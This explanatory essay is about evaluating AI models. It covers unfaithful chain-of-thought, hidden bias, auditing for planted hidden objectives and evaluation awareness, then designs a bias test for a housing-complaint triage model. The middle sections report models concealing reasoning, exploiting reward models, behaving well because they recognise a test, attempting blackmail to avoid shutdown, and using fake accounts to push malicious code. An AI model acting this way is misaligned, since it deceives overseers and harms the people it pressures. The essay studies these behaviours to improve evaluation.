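| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

For the professor hint, the gap is over 40 points. The models seem to have mentioned the professor nearly every time, but in almost half the cases the judge did not classify their reasoning as relying on the professor's opinion. An evaluator could therefore report either that models hardly ever conceal this hint or that they do so about half the time. Young also ran each question only once with each hint and once without. Some answers may have switched to the hinted option by chance, and in those cases the hint had no influence for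 the model to acknowledge.

A user who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who also sees the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counts 10,506 answers that changed to match a hint. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. In one example, the hinted model skips options that lead to the correct answer and reasons towards the hinted one. The text may then accurately show the steps that led to the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts the reasoning at different sentences to find out where a hint takes effect, since the hint could change how the model frames the question at the start or bias each step slightly. But someone testing for bias also needs to know which attribute set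 off the steps, and an accurate account of the steps can leave that out.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such omissions in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They had a language model propose attributes that might matter and write a matched pair of applications for each. They flagged an attribute if it shifted a model's decisions significantly and the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed. The flagged attributes included some that earlier manual tests had not covered, such as Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing. In hiring, most of the gender and race effects favoured women and applicants with names associated with Black Americans.

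In one case, a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate for loans by 3.7 percentage points across 2,500 applications. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. The other 87.6% may not all show concealment, because many of those decisions may have changed by chance. The reported significance level implies about 350 changed decisions, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If chance changes are equally common in both directions, they could account for up to 260 of the 350, and religion would be the wrong explanation for those. That would leave about 90 decisions changed by religion, and the model cited religion in about 43. It could therefore have cited religion in nearly half of the cases where religion made a difference. The bias is well supported, but how often the model omits it from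 its explanations is much less certain.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Training-data attribution tries to identify which training examples caused a behaviour. The most direct way is to remove some examples, train the model again and compare the results, but nobody can afford to do this for every example in a large dataset. Cheaper methods estimate the effect from the weights. Let s be the change in the weights from a training step on one example, and let r record how strongly the output in question responds to each weight. Then

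contribution of the example ≈ s · r

added up over all the steps that used the example.

For instance, the two-weight model y = a·x₁ + b·x₂ could start with both weights at zero and a step size of 0.1. Example A has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, example B has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the correct answer to both is 1. A step on A raises both weights by 0.1, while a step on B raises only a. If the developers want to know why the model responds to the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, they can trace the response to A, because A contributed 0.1 to the output and B contributed nothing. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, are a more elaborate method that estimates how removing an example and retraining would change the model.

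These estimates don't depend on what an example is about, so they might identify the number sequences that passed on a trait in the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, who could not find the trait by reading the data. But a behaviour may not come from any single example. Betley and colleagues caused broad misalignment with 6,000 insecure programs, and removing any one of them would probably have made almost no difference. Attribution also doesn't show which rule the model learned from an example, because an example usually fits several.

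A coarser method is to compare copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. The Anthropic researchers used the J-lens this way on a model that had learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks. Its developers first trained it on documents describing the exploits, then rewarded it on coding tasks, then gave it safety training. The researchers applied the lens at the start of the model's responses to 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the lens's output. These words were already common after the document training, rose further after the coding tasks, and fell after the safety training but did not disappear. A comparison model showed almost none.

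The words therefore seem to have come from the documents. It is less clear whether the documents had already given the model a harmful aim, since reading about cheating might make such words more prominent even in a model that doesn't cheat. Repeating the comparison with documents that condemn the exploits would help to distinguish these explanations. If the words appeared in that comparison too, a monitor that looked for them would raise false alarms.

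### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find a model's objective without being told what to look for. They trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score responses during preference training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. The model also exploited biases that were described in its training text but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. This is evidence that it had learned a general rule, to do whatever reward models score highly, as well as particular habits such as adding chocolate.

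Four teams then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. Between them they used analysis of its internal features, searches of the training data and prompts designed to draw out the behaviour. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team lacked it, so skill or luck may explain part of the difference.

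Later work on the same objective supports the same conclusion. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* describes a rebuilt version of the model that uses Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic reports that simple conversational methods failed to reveal the objective, but that an internal feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the biases. It is unclear whether a team that didn't already know the objective would have understood what this feature meant. The same doubt applies to the J-lens, because the researchers already knew which words to look for. It showed "reward" and "bias" in the original model even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23.

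Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. A language model then investigated each version and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the version to continue.

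Tools that read or altered internal activity helped less, and their effect depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. In one group of models trained on documents that described the behaviour, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In models trained on demonstrations of it, the rate stayed at about 34%. One tool, meant to make the target more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the investigating model, which sometimes underused the tool or failed to separate the evidence from noise.

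Planted objectives are useful because researchers know the right answer and can count how often a method misses it. But the success rate on planted objectives is not the chance of finding one that arose in ordinary training. Such an objective probably comes more from demonstrations and rewards than from documents describing it, so the lower figures may be the better guide. It may also be a mixture of several rules that no short description fits. The scoring also did not penalise false positives. A run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counted as a success, but in a real audit nobody would know which of the ten was correct.

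### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model mentions being in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic suspected that recognising a test has a fairly harmless effect, making the model's ethical principles more prominent. But Apollo, an independent evaluator, said it could not rule out that recognition partly explained the model's low rates of deception, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*.

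Such counts depend on how a model phrases its answers. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card (the developer's published report on a new model and its tests). Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently.

Anthropic also looks for cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the method from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence connects the model's recognition of the test to a concrete choice it made.

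| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

A model that recognised a test without acting on it would score below 6, so these percentages don't measure the share of tests that each model recognised. They also don't show whether recognition improved the model's behaviour. In cheema's view, the card gives little or no information about the direction or size of the effect. Recognition could even make a model look worse than it is, if the model treats a harmful act as harmless because the situation isn't real.

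Researchers can check a method for false positives by running it on real conversations, where it should rarely find test recognition. The blog Live in the Future reports that another Anthropic method found unspoken recognition in 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, 16% of tests involving destructive code, and less than 1% of real conversations. This account is second-hand, and the conversations may also have differed from the tests in subject. Missed cases are harder to estimate. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

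A researcher can also tell the model that it is in a test and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result, which comes from a single task, very tentative. The added line may also have worked as a reminder to behave well, which would lower the rate even if the model had already recognised the test.

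### How much good behaviour depended on recognition

In July 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude may have behaved well in one test partly because it knew it was being tested. The statement was based on an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The researchers ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. The model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of runs it described the situation as a test in its reasoning. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything.

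The researchers then removed the internal patterns for about 30 words and word fragments of this kind. Mentions of a test fell to 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. Before the removal it had made no attempts in 180 runs, which by the 3/n rule is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, so the increase is unlikely to be chance. In the other 167 runs the model still made no attempt, and it often reasoned that blackmail is wrong in any situation. The experiment therefore supports the words "in part" for this model and scenario.

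In 29% of the unaltered runs, about 52 runs, the model did not mention a test, and none of these runs included blackmail. If the model had failed to recognise the test in those runs, and blackmail then occurred at a rate of 7%, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing none. It seems likely that the model often recognised the test without mentioning it. Another possibility is that removing the patterns did more than remove recognition, since the list included general words such as "false" and "experiment", which a model may also need for other reasoning.

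Recognition changes how an evaluator should read a low failure rate. Let r be the share of test cases the model recognises, and let m and u be its rates of misbehaviour in recognised and unrecognised cases. Then

measured rate = r·m + (1 − r)·u

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test cases, and never when it recognises the test. If it recognises 40% of cases (r), its misbehaviour rate in the remaining cases (u) is about 1.7%, so the measured rate is only slightly too low. If it recognises 90%, u is 10%. In ordinary use there is no test to recognise, so u is usually the better guide to what users will meet, but the developer can't calculate it without a good estimate of r. Even then, u applies only to situations like those in the test. Anthropic advises caution with failure rates from its own audits, because its researchers search for scenarios that produce interesting failures.

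The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because they were trained better or because they recognised the test. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, but may not if it came from recognising the test.

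## Designing an evaluation that separates rival rules

The housing office can combine most of these methods in one evaluation, because they rule out different rival rules. Suppose the office has added a batch of informal complaints to the old ones and retrained its model, and the new model again scores 98% on a held-out test. The office now has to decide whether the model is fit to use.

### A requirement that can fail

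"The model treats all tenants fairly" is too vague to test, because no result clearly counts against it. The office could instead require the model to miss fewer than 5% of complaints that report a danger to health. This limit would apply separately to complaints in formal and informal English, and to those that name the danger and those that only describe its signs. The model would fail if it missed 5% or more in any of these groups, even if its average was good.

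The 5% limit is a judgement about acceptable risk. The earlier model that followed the intended rule still missed 2% of informal danger reports, so it would have failed a 1% limit too. That may be the right outcome if a missed gas leak can kill someone, because a model can follow the right rule and still make too many mistakes to be safe.

Vague criteria may also make a model less consistent. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients. Two runs on the same patient led to different decisions about intensive care 2.2% of the time. For "controlled-substance caution", which came with no criteria, two runs differed 17.9% of the time. Only one output was undefined, so this result doesn't show that vagueness was the cause.

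### Cases on which the rules disagree

Next, the office lists other rules that would fit its old complaints. Staff may remember patterns in the files, and the model's past errors may suggest more rules. Three plausible rivals classify a complaint as urgent if it reports a danger in formal English, if it contains a word like "gas" or "mould", or if it reports a danger in a building that has had urgent complaints before. The table shows how each rule would classify five complaints. All but the last come from buildings with earlier urgent complaints.

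| Complaint | Intended rule | Formal dangers | Danger words | Building's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boiler appears to be leaking gas." | Urgent | Urgent | Urgent | Urgent |
| "theres gas coming out the cooker" | Urgent | Not urgent | Urgent | Urgent |
| "We have all had headaches since the boiler was serviced." | Urgent | Urgent | Not urgent | Urgent |
| "Thank you for repairing the gas leak so quickly." | Not urgent | Not urgent | Urgent | Not urgent |
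| "The boiler appears to be leaking gas." (no earlier urgent complaints) | Urgent | Urgent | Urgent | Not urgent |

The first complaint can't separate any of the rules, and neither can most of the danger reports in the old files. Each of the other complaints exposes one rival rule.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how much evidence such cases provide. Let q₁ be the chance that a bad model fails a case, and q₀ the chance that a good model does. If a model passes n independent cases without a failure, the odds that it is the bad one change by a factor of

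((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

The two original housing models each got 2% of random complaints wrong. A correct answer on a random complaint is therefore equally likely from either model, and no number of them changes the odds between the two. The rival model failed on every informal danger report, so a single correct answer on one of these rules it out. A real model is more likely to follow a mixture of rules. If such a model failed on 60% of these reports, five correct answers out of five would still reduce its odds relative to the other model by a factor of about 88. A few well-chosen cases can detect a strong shortcut, but showing that a failure rate is low takes many more.

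### How many cases

By the 3/n rule, a model that passes all n independent test cases has a failure rate of at most about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is slightly lower for small n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* applies the rule to small medical trials in which no patient has a given side effect.

| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
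|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the model fails once, ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 475 cases instead of 300. The cases also have to be independent, because 300 rewordings of one letter about a gas leak provide little evidence about how the model handles other dangers.

Collecting or writing 300 informal danger reports on purpose takes much less work than finding them by random sampling. These reports made up 2% of the old complaints, so a random sample of about 15,000 complaints would contain 300 on average, with about an even chance of fewer. To be 95% sure of getting 300, the office would need roughly 16,500 complaints. The original test of 10,000 complaints contained 200 such reports, so even a perfect result on those would not have excluded a failure rate of 1.4%.

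### Results by group

Suppose staff choose 300 different dangers and write four versions of each: a formal and an informal one that name the danger, and a formal and an informal one that describe only its signs. The table shows invented results for the retrained model.

| Version | Missed, out of 300 | Miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, danger named | 6 | 2% | 3.9% |
| Informal, danger named | 9 | 3% | 5.2% |
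| Formal, signs only | 45 | 15% | 19% |
| Informal, signs only | 120 | 40% | 45% |

The model clearly fails the requirement when tenants describe only the signs of a danger. The result for informal complaints that name the danger is inconclusive, because the measured rate of 3% is below the limit but the upper bound is above it. Testing more cases could settle this.

The retraining seems to have fixed most of the style problem, but the model is also relying on danger words. To confirm this, staff could test it on harmless letters that contain these words, such as thank-you notes for repairs. The two features also interact. Informal style adds one percentage point to the miss rate when the tenant names the danger, but 25 points when the tenant does not. If staff had changed only one feature at a time, they would not have seen the 40% miss rate.

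To give the overall miss rate in use, these figures must be weighted by how common each version is, because the four versions are equally common only in the test. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, warns that projecting its results to real hospitals would require similar weighting. If the four versions make up 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of real danger reports, in the table's order, the model misses 7.4% of them. If text messages change the mix to 20%, 50%, 5% and 25%, it misses about 12.7%.

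### Testing the pairs

Each danger appears in both styles, so the versions also form matched pairs. To test whether the model favours one style, the office can use McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with the same verdict and compares how many verdicts flip in each direction. If style makes no difference, each flip is equally likely to go either way.

Suppose the model catches only the formal version in 7 of the pairs that name the danger, and only the informal version in 4. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance 55% of the time (p = 0.55), so there is no good evidence of a preference. Now suppose the split is 90 to 15 for the pairs that describe only signs. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than once in a million tests.

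The flip rate alone is a poor substitute for this test. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the model marks the formal and the informal version of a complaint as urgent. If it read the same version twice, its verdicts would differ at a rate of 2p(1 − p), which Bellibatlu and colleagues call the instability floor. They show that

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.8. The floors are 18% and 32%, which average 25%, and the expected flip rate is 26%, so a bias of ten percentage points adds only one point to the flip rate. An evaluator who measured the floor only on informal complaints would find it higher than the flip rate and might conclude that there was no bias. But in 300 pairs, the expected split is 54 flips in favour of the formal version and 24 in favour of the informal one, which McNemar's test would detect (p is about 0.001). The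 test can still miss biases that cancel out, for example if the model favours formal letters about gas and informal letters about mould.

The floor depends on the model and how it is run. Bellibatlu and colleagues found floors from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. Taking the majority verdict of five runs removed 39% of the main model's floor. The office therefore has to measure the floor with the settings it will use.

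The office also needs a baseline for how often harmless rewording changes a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1% of its answers, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also reanalysed a study that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style. After they allowed for the effect of paraphrasing, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. If they used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six.

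This does not show that gender has no effect, since a small difference in flip rates can hide a directional bias. The same method found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies. Yang and colleagues also recommend comparing the model's probabilities, not just its verdicts. A drop from 95% to 85% in the probability of "urgent" doesn't change the verdict, so it isn't counted in the flip rate. The office should add a third version of each letter, reworded but still formal, and test whether changing the style has a larger effect than rewording alone.

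### Many subgroups

The office may also want to compare tenants by language, age and district. If it tests 20 groups that the model treats alike and counts any p-value below 0.05 as bias, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests. *EQUITRIAGE* makes 20 comparisons between pairs of models, so it requires a p-value below 0.0025.

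Testing more groups also makes false reassurance more likely. With a limit of 1%, the office needs about 600 clean cases per group, instead of 300, to keep the chance of wrongly passing any of 20 groups below 5%. The Bonferroni correction also makes real biases harder to detect, and here a missed bias is probably worse than a false alarm. A reasonable compromise is to choose a few comparisons in advance, treat any other suspicious result as a lead, and test it on new letters.

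### Retraining, reasons and follow-up

The test results apply to one trained copy of the model. If the office trains 20 copies with different seeds and they differ on the targeted cases, its training data do not determine which rule the model learns. If the office then picks the copy with the best result, that copy needs a final test on letters that played no part in the choice, because its score may be partly luck. For example, if all 20 copies had a true miss rate of 3% and made independent errors, the best-scoring one would typically miss only about 4 of 300 cases, or 1.3%.

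The office can also use a rubric to score the model's explanations of its verdicts. If the model marks the letter about headaches as urgent and mentions carbon monoxide, it can do more than look for danger words. But it may not have used that reason to reach its verdict, so explanations are better for suggesting new rival rules than for ruling any out.

None of these tests can detect a mistake that staff also made when they labelled the old complaints. For example, they may have called a complaint urgent when the tenant had phoned repeatedly. To find such mistakes, the office has to send inspectors to some of the flats whose complaints the model marked as not urgent. If one in 500 of these complaints involves a danger, 300 random visits have a 55% chance of finding none. The office should therefore visit more of the flats in groups where the model did badly, and keep some random visits to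 catch unexpected problems.

| Step | Rival it can exclude | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Memorising old complaints | Rules that agree on nearly all old complaints |
| Targeted cases | Formal dangers, danger words, building's record | A rival that nobody listed |
| Results by group | A rule that fails one group and keeps a high average | Groups that nobody separated |
| Matched pairs | A rule that favours one style | Biases that cancel out |
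| Repeated training | A rule that only some copies learn | A rule that all copies share |
| Scored reasons | Danger words, if the reasons are the real ones | Reasons invented afterwards |
| Follow-up visits | The staff's own mistaken rule | Rare dangers in flats that nobody visits |

### Construct validity

A high score on the 300 dangers matters only if it is good evidence that the model recognises dangers in real complaints. That depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for properties they can't observe directly, such as personality. The office can check construct validity by testing whether the score predicts what inspectors find. It should also check that the score doesn't mostly reflect something else, such as how well the model handles misspellings.

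Many published tests offer little evidence that separates rival rules. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
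| Report uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Contested concepts were the subject of 47.8% of the definitions. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem because they tried to measure concepts such as "harmlessness". The percentages are approximate because most papers had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review.

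### Can a test measure ethics?

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A benchmark compares a model's answers with correct ones, so an ethics benchmark needs correct moral answers.
2. Researchers often take these from moral dilemmas, which philosophers design to have no right answer.
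3. Surveys don't supply them either. The Moral Machine experiment asked people online whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, but what people say they want doesn't establish what the car ought to do.
4. Treating any set of answers as correct assumes that there are moral facts and that we can know them, which philosophers dispute.
5. Even if there are such facts, the world contains too many rare situations for any dataset to cover.

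The first four steps give good reason not to call a model "ethical" on the basis of its score. The office can still test whether its model meets a stated requirement without taking a position on whether moral facts exist. The fifth step is weaker as an argument specifically about ethics, since rare situations are also a problem for tests of medical software. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the consequences are worse when a model meets an unfamiliar moral situation. That is a reason to claim less from a test, but testing is still possible.

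One proposal is to assess how well a system matches particular values and to state whose values they are. This makes the standard explicit but doesn't establish that it is a good one, because a model could perfectly match bad values, such as those of a negligent landlord.

### Who sets the standard

Suppose the office has too few inspectors to answer every alarm on the same day. Its managers may accept more missed dangers to avoid false alarms that delay the response to real emergencies. A tenants' association may prefer extra false alarms to missed dangers. Both want to protect tenants, but they would set different limits for the model.

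Letting whoever builds the system choose is simple, but the builder's interests may distort the choice. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that people may prefer to buy a self-driving car that always protects its passengers, even if swerving to save five pedestrians would be right. Asking the public shows what most people want, but a majority can neglect a minority's interests. Choosing a moral theory would not end the dispute either. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that even if utilitarianism were correct, we would still have to ask whose utility counts.

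An elected council could reasonably claim the authority to choose between the managers' standard and the association's without claiming to have found the true answer. Evaluators can help by scoring the model against both. If the managers and the association agree on 280 of 300 test letters, the model's score on those letters doesn't depend on who is right. The council can look at the other 20 to see what it has to decide. Bean and colleagues recommend reporting how raters' judgements vary and whether groups of raters differ, instead of reducing the judgements to one label.

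### When developers train on the test

The model did poorly on the 300 letters that describe only signs. Adding them to the training data may well improve the model, but evaluators can then no longer use them to test whether it has learned to recognise dangers or only those letters.

Developers can make a test less reliable without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and keeping whichever scores best. This gradually selects for models that fit the quirks of the test. Bean and colleagues cite evidence that models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind as those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They recommend checking whether test items have leaked into training data and keeping some items back.

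The office has several ways to keep a test useful.

- **A private test set** lets it compare successive versions of the model on the same letters. But each score reveals a little about the set, and a company that hosts the model may be able to see the letters.
- **Fresh cases**, such as last month's complaints, can't have been in the training data of an older model. They may be easier or harder than earlier ones, so the office should run the old and new models on the same fresh set. Letters written from a template are only partly fresh, because a model can learn the template.
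- **Outside evaluators** have less reason to want a good result, and can keep their cases from the developer. They may still depend on the developer for access or payment, and may overlook the same rivals.

The office could use a private test set for routine checks and save fresh letters from an outside evaluator for the final decision. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that repeated use has made the private set unreliable. The letters should also look like real complaints, in case the model behaves differently on text that looks like a test.

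### What to report

Reporting an upper bound is already standard practice in drug safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, regulations require reporting an upper limit of 3/n on its risk, where n is the number of patients. The same calculation works for subgroups by age and gender. A trial with 3,000 patients might exclude a risk above 0.1% overall, but only a risk above 3% in a subgroup of 100.

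A report on the housing model should give the number of cases, the number of misses and the upper bound for each group, because finding no failures means little without the number of cases. It should also state how many comparisons the office made, including those that found nothing, and which letters influenced training or the choice of model.

### Cost and stakes

The obvious objection is that few organisations can afford all this. Writing 1,200 letters at five minutes each takes 100 hours, before anyone checks them or visits a flat. Gupta and colleagues suggest choosing among possible evaluations by their expected value:

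value = information gained − ethical harm − cost

Ethical harm here means harm that the evaluation itself causes. If the office tested its model by letting it handle half the complaints alone, some tenants could wait days with a gas leak. Running the model alongside staff, who still make every decision, would give much of the same information without that danger.

The formula can also help decide how many cases to use. For a program that sorts holiday photographs, 20 cases for each suspected shortcut may be enough, since passing all 20 rules out failure rates above about 14%. The housing model needs hundreds of cases, because a tenant could die if it misses a danger. A language model could draft the letters, but people would need to check that each one still describes the intended danger.

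Testing for very rare harms may take more cases than is practical. Suppose a harm occurs in either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 200,000 cases. By Kaur's formula, even 100,000 cases without a failure would reduce the odds of the higher rate by only about 40%. Kaur compared eight sets of safety tests with this kind of limit and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If the office worries about a rare but deadly mistake, it would do better to limit what the model decides, for example by having a person read every complaint from a flat with a gas boiler.
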